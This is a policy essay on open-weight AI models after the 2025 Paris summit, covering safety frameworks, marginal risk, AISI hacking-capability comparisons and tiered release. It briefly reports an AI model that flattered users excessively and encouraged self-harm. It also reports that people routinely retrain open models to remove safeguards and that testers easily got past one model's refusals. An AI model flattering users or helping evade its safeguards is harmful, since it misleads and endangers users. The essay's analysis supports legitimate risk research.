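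The research organisation METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* still lists twelve, although four more companies had joined the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral among six signatories without a framework, with 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral had still not kept its promise ten months after the deadline. Mensch had said in 2024 that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models. If he still believed that, Mistral could have published a framework explaining why and describing the tests that supported his view.

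Publishing a framework was also a fairly low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### Openness as a danger

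Bengio had the clearest argument about openness itself with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, they met on a panel shortly before the summit. Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* describes a closed-door panel on the Monday the summit opened.

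Fu thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" report and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which came to about 400 pages. She teased him about the name of the AI Safety Institute, saying that China had called its own version a network to emphasise collaboration. She also argued that building AI on open-source foundations was the most effective way to prevent harm, because it gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". The secrecy of the big technology companies, she added, made people nervous.

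Bengio disagreed, because open source also lets criminals misuse the technology. But he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to find problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, whose developer had not shared its code.

These positions are compatible. Fu was talking about how people find a model's flaws, and Bengio about what someone can do with the model whether or not anyone has found those flaws. Bengio's concession therefore leaves open which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between a weak model and a very capable one. Fu was also worried about the dangers of AI, and told the panel that if China and the United States could not work together, "the probability of the machine winning will be high". LeCun defended open models partly because he thought such fears were misplaced, while Fu wanted open models despite sharing some of the fears.

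Mowshowitz was harsher than Bengio but gave less of an argument. Near the end of a long post mostly about Vance, the Paris statement and the companies' safety frameworks, he wrote that Europeans were cheering for DeepSeek and open source because they disliked the Americans and wanted to believe that the EU still mattered. He accused them of giving no thought to how "highly capable open AIs" could be compatible with European government, "let alone human survival", but did not explain there why they would be incompatible.

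Some other critics welcomed things that supporters of open models had praised. Wildeford called the money for Current AI "clearly a good thing" and noted that DeepSeek had pushed American companies to lower their prices, which he hoped French developers might also do. He objected that France had joined the race and stopped discussing the risks, a complaint that would apply equally to closed models.

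### The reply that extreme risks are a distraction

In *The Paris AI Summit*, by contrast, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed "a shift away from the 'AI safety' rhetoric" about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They were disappointed instead that the leading democracies could not agree on how to regulate AI.

A common form of this view is that talk about extinction takes attention away from harms that are already happening. The Paris summit was a rough test of that, and the result was discouraging, because much of the attention that had gone to extreme risks seems to have gone to economic opportunity. Davies quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who said that the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms" either. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of current harms muted, and the main new measures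 on energy and jobs were the observatories. One summit cannot settle the question, particularly one whose hosts wanted investment.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of the objection. He thought it would be a mistake for the next summit to put extreme risks, diversity and social harms back on one agenda, and preferred separate talks, each with its own technical experts. Campos and Touzet similarly suggested dividing future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for public benefits.

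The most pointed reply was MacCarthy's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The title refers to Tegmark's complaint that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley Park. MacCarthy considers existential risk far-fetched and a distraction from "real and urgent risks". He regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed the statement, because their signatures would have helped to push existential risk aside for good.

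However, MacCarthy's list of real risks includes disinformation and bias, but also chemical and biological weapons made by people without expertise, and cyberattacks more severe than before. Bengio's report covers the same dangers, and Russell, Amodei and Wildeford also worried about them. The Paris statement mentions disinformation but neither weapons nor cyberattacks, so the two governments would have endorsed a text that left out much of what MacCarthy wanted them to address. His argument counters the critics' fear of losing control over AI but supports their complaint about misuse. He also holds that these risks "have to be managed at the model level", which is harder once a developer has published the weights.

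## Whether releasing weights adds risk

A criminal can use a downloaded model, but can also use search engines, textbooks and models that are already public. The danger of a release is therefore its marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it does not, all else equal. Marginal risk depends on the tools people already have as much as on the model.

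The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described a broad consensus that this was the right way to judge openness. The measure is harder to apply than to agree on, as a simple example shows.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year before anyone publishes an open-weight model. Ten developers then publish models one after another, each a little better than the last, and each release adds four attacks a year. An eleventh developer publishes a near copy of the tenth model, which adds one attack a year because it is slightly cheaper to run.

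| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Marginal risk | Total added so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| Second model | 104 | 108 | 4 | 8 |
| Tenth model | 136 | 140 | 4 | 40 |
| Near copy of the tenth | 140 | 141 | 1 | 41 |

The eleventh developer can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, but the same model would have added about 40 attacks a year if the developer had published it first. If every developer follows a rule against releases that add more than five attacks, all eleven models pass and attacks still rise by 41%.

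If two developers are about to publish similar models, each can say that its own release makes little difference because the other's is coming anyway, even though the extra attacks these models enable would not happen if both held back.

Bengio called the gradual build-up a "boiling frog" scenario, and argued that companies or regulators first need to set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate. Meta's 2025 framework is vulnerable to this problem because its baseline moves. Better defences can counteract the build-up by reducing the harm a given model makes possible.

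### The case against release

The usual case against releasing a powerful model's weights has three premises: nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how people use the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out all three in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Their co-authors include Bengio, as well as a researcher at Hugging Face and several at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

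They contrast two OpenAI models to show how releasing weights affects a developer's ability to recall a model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio pointed out that even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models of its time, fits on a USB stick.

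The same permanence protects customers who depend on the model, but its effect on competition across the whole market is less clear. In Bengio's assessment, open weights probably increase competition among companies that build applications, but it is uncertain how they affect competition among the developers of the underlying models. A developer whose open model becomes the industry standard can incorporate outsiders' improvements into its own products for free and recruit people who already know its technology.

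Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers have tried to make removal harder, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than adding defences afterwards. This approach reduced what models know about biological weapons in some experiments, but OpenAI's version was ineffective in gpt-oss. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

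But researchers also need the freedom to retrain a model. They have used R1's weights for independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Speakers of minority languages can also adapt a model to their language when its developer has no commercial reason to do so. A developer cannot permit these changes and physically prevent harmful ones, because both involve further training on new data.

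When people run a model on their own computers, the developer cannot check who they are or close their accounts. A hospital may prefer to run it that way so that patient records never leave the building. Openness also brings the outside scrutiny that Baker and Fu Ying praised in Paris. But without monitoring, researchers have little data on how much harm or good a released model has done, which is a problem for both sides.

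The three premises are largely correct, and defenders of open models have little reason to deny them. But they are all about control and apply equally to a small translation model that could not help anyone do serious harm. The case against a particular release also depends on whether the model gives attackers something they cannot get as easily elsewhere.

The case against releasing weights may also be mainly about misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. Their guide comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer with an interest in continuing to publish models. But if they are right, a critic whose main fear is loss of control has little reason to object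 to openness in particular.

### Whether restricting access could backfire

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights may move risk instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For most other countries, adapting a downloaded model is one of the few ways to gain AI capacity of their own. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to obtain them informally, depend on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Some of this activity would move to places where nobody can audit it.

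The evidence for this is mostly by analogy. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. In both cases, the products already existed and somebody was willing to supply them. But if a developer never publishes a model's weights, nobody can pass them on without stealing them first, and as of December 2025 no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

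Gomes has a better point, which is that withholding a model's weights does not eliminate the danger. Some companies let customers retrain their closed models over the internet, and researchers have shown that this too can remove safeguards, though the company can at least stop offering the service.

The argument is a strong objection to one country banning a model that people can download from another, but a much weaker objection to a developer withholding a model more capable than any yet published. Gomes does not claim that openness is safe, and proposes building checks into the chips that run the models, which would require new hardware and international agreement.

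### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, did not recommend for or against open release. It included some direct evidence about marginal risk, but the findings were mixed. In early studies of biological weapons, people with internet access and a 2023 chatbot found relevant information at about the same rate as people with internet access alone. By contrast, several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had significantly increased child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Bengio also noted that most research did not measure the marginal risk of open models.

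Whether releasing weights added risk depended on the model and the harm. The biological result supported people who thought the fears were exaggerated, but it covered only chatbots from 2023 and could not settle the question for later ones.

In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) moved open weights from the chapter on risks to the one on managing them. The basic facts about recall and safeguards stayed the same, but the new edition is more cautious about marginal risk, which it presents as "one approach" that is complex in practice. It repeats the warning that small increases add up. It also says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including those that remain after someone removes the safeguards. This is close to a recommendation, which the report is meant to avoid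 making. The section on open weights no longer discusses competition.

The largest change was in the gap between open and closed models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead by less than a year. Their chart, which combines 39 tests into one score, shows a gap of about a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, also from outside data. These estimates depend on the tests chosen, but AISI likewise found that the gap had narrowed over two years.

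The second edition also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If open models are less than a year behind, similar abilities could soon be available without those safeguards. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. This forecast is based on general tests, and a model can match another on average while being worse at helping novices develop biological weapons.

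### The gap in hacking skills

AISI published a more specific measurement in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first test had 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones needing more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

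The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model. AISI put the gap over both tests at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. One full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who easily got around V4-Pro's occasional refusals.

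These results show roughly how long defenders have before a skill found in closed models becomes available to anyone. They do not measure marginal risk, which is judged against a baseline that includes the best open model already public. They do give a hint of what one release added. On the separate tasks, the best open model tested went from Opus 4.5's level to Opus 4.6's in about two months, which resembles one of the small steps in the worked example.

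AISI's results do not show how many extra attacks such a step causes. The simulated network had no defenders. AISI also tested only hacking, so the gap for biology could be larger or smaller. It cannot tell whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in hacking skill it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

### What attackers were using

That September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The rise affected many sectors, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

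In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as explaining that attackers were using software originally written to test a network's defences, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. With these tools, attackers could search for weaknesses faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost.

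This is better evidence of harm than any laboratory test, and it shows that the concern about misuse had a real basis. But the NCSC said only that attackers used open models or bought access from resellers, not how many did each. If every open model vanished, some attackers would presumably switch to resellers and pay more, while others might give up. The marginal risk of open weights is the amount of harm that would be avoided in that case, which the agency did not estimate. The contribution of any single release is even harder to determine.

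The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A supporter of open models can fairly conclude that better security would do more good than restricting release. However, many organisations had neglected those precautions for years, and the marginal risk of a release depends on people's actual defences, which may be much worse than they should be.

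### Tiered release

A developer can release models in tiers, with more openness for those it has shown to be safe, instead of publishing every model or none. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed this in *Beyond the Binary*, a paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They criticised the Paris statement for endorsing open-source AI without distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest. The distinction matters because a rule suited to the largest models would be pointless for the smallest, and some of the ten most downloaded text models of July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

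Tse and colleagues describe how the tiers could work. A developer publishes the weights if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even if someone altered the model to make it harmful. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer can start with approved researchers and auditors, or run the model on its own servers while it decides whether to publish the weights. If the model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of help with a biological attack, the developer suspends the release. Each limit should apply at a lower level of ability for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't control an open model after release.

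Starting with a small group gives a developer time to discover unexpected uses while it can still change its mind. But people in the middle tier miss some of the main benefits of openness. They may not be able to run the model privately, and the developer can still end their access. Tse and colleagues want developers to set the limits by weighing a model's abilities, its possible users and society's defences together. That is sensible, but relying on judgement makes it hard for an outsider to show that a developer has broken the rules.

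A more serious problem is that developers set different limits. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The cautious company then gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. Tiered release would therefore work much better if the leading open-model developers adopted similar limits.

### What the developers did after the summit

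Meta went on to publish the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it did not publish an assessment of them against its own safety framework, so outsiders could not check whether the framework had affected the decision to release them. By November LeCun was leaving the company.

Mistral signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which Meta had refused to sign. The code covers open-weight models too, and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release because the models are difficult to monitor afterwards. Mistral's signing is hard to reconcile with Mensch's 2024 remark that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, although a company may sign a code simply because it makes complying with the law easier. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a scheme for filtering users' requests, but no tests for dangerous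 capabilities. Hugging Face and Meta were among the companies that reviewed drafts of both editions of the International AI Safety Report, though this does not imply that they agreed with it.

In August 2025, about six months after Altman's remark about being on the wrong side of history, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it retrained versions of the models for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which accounts for the removal of safeguards more directly than testing the model as published, although OpenAI ran the test itself and set the threshold.

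METR had listed Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, among the companies without a safety framework. By November 2026, Z.AI had helped write the guide by Tse and colleagues, which describes a staged release of its model GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then gave more people access over the internet, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.
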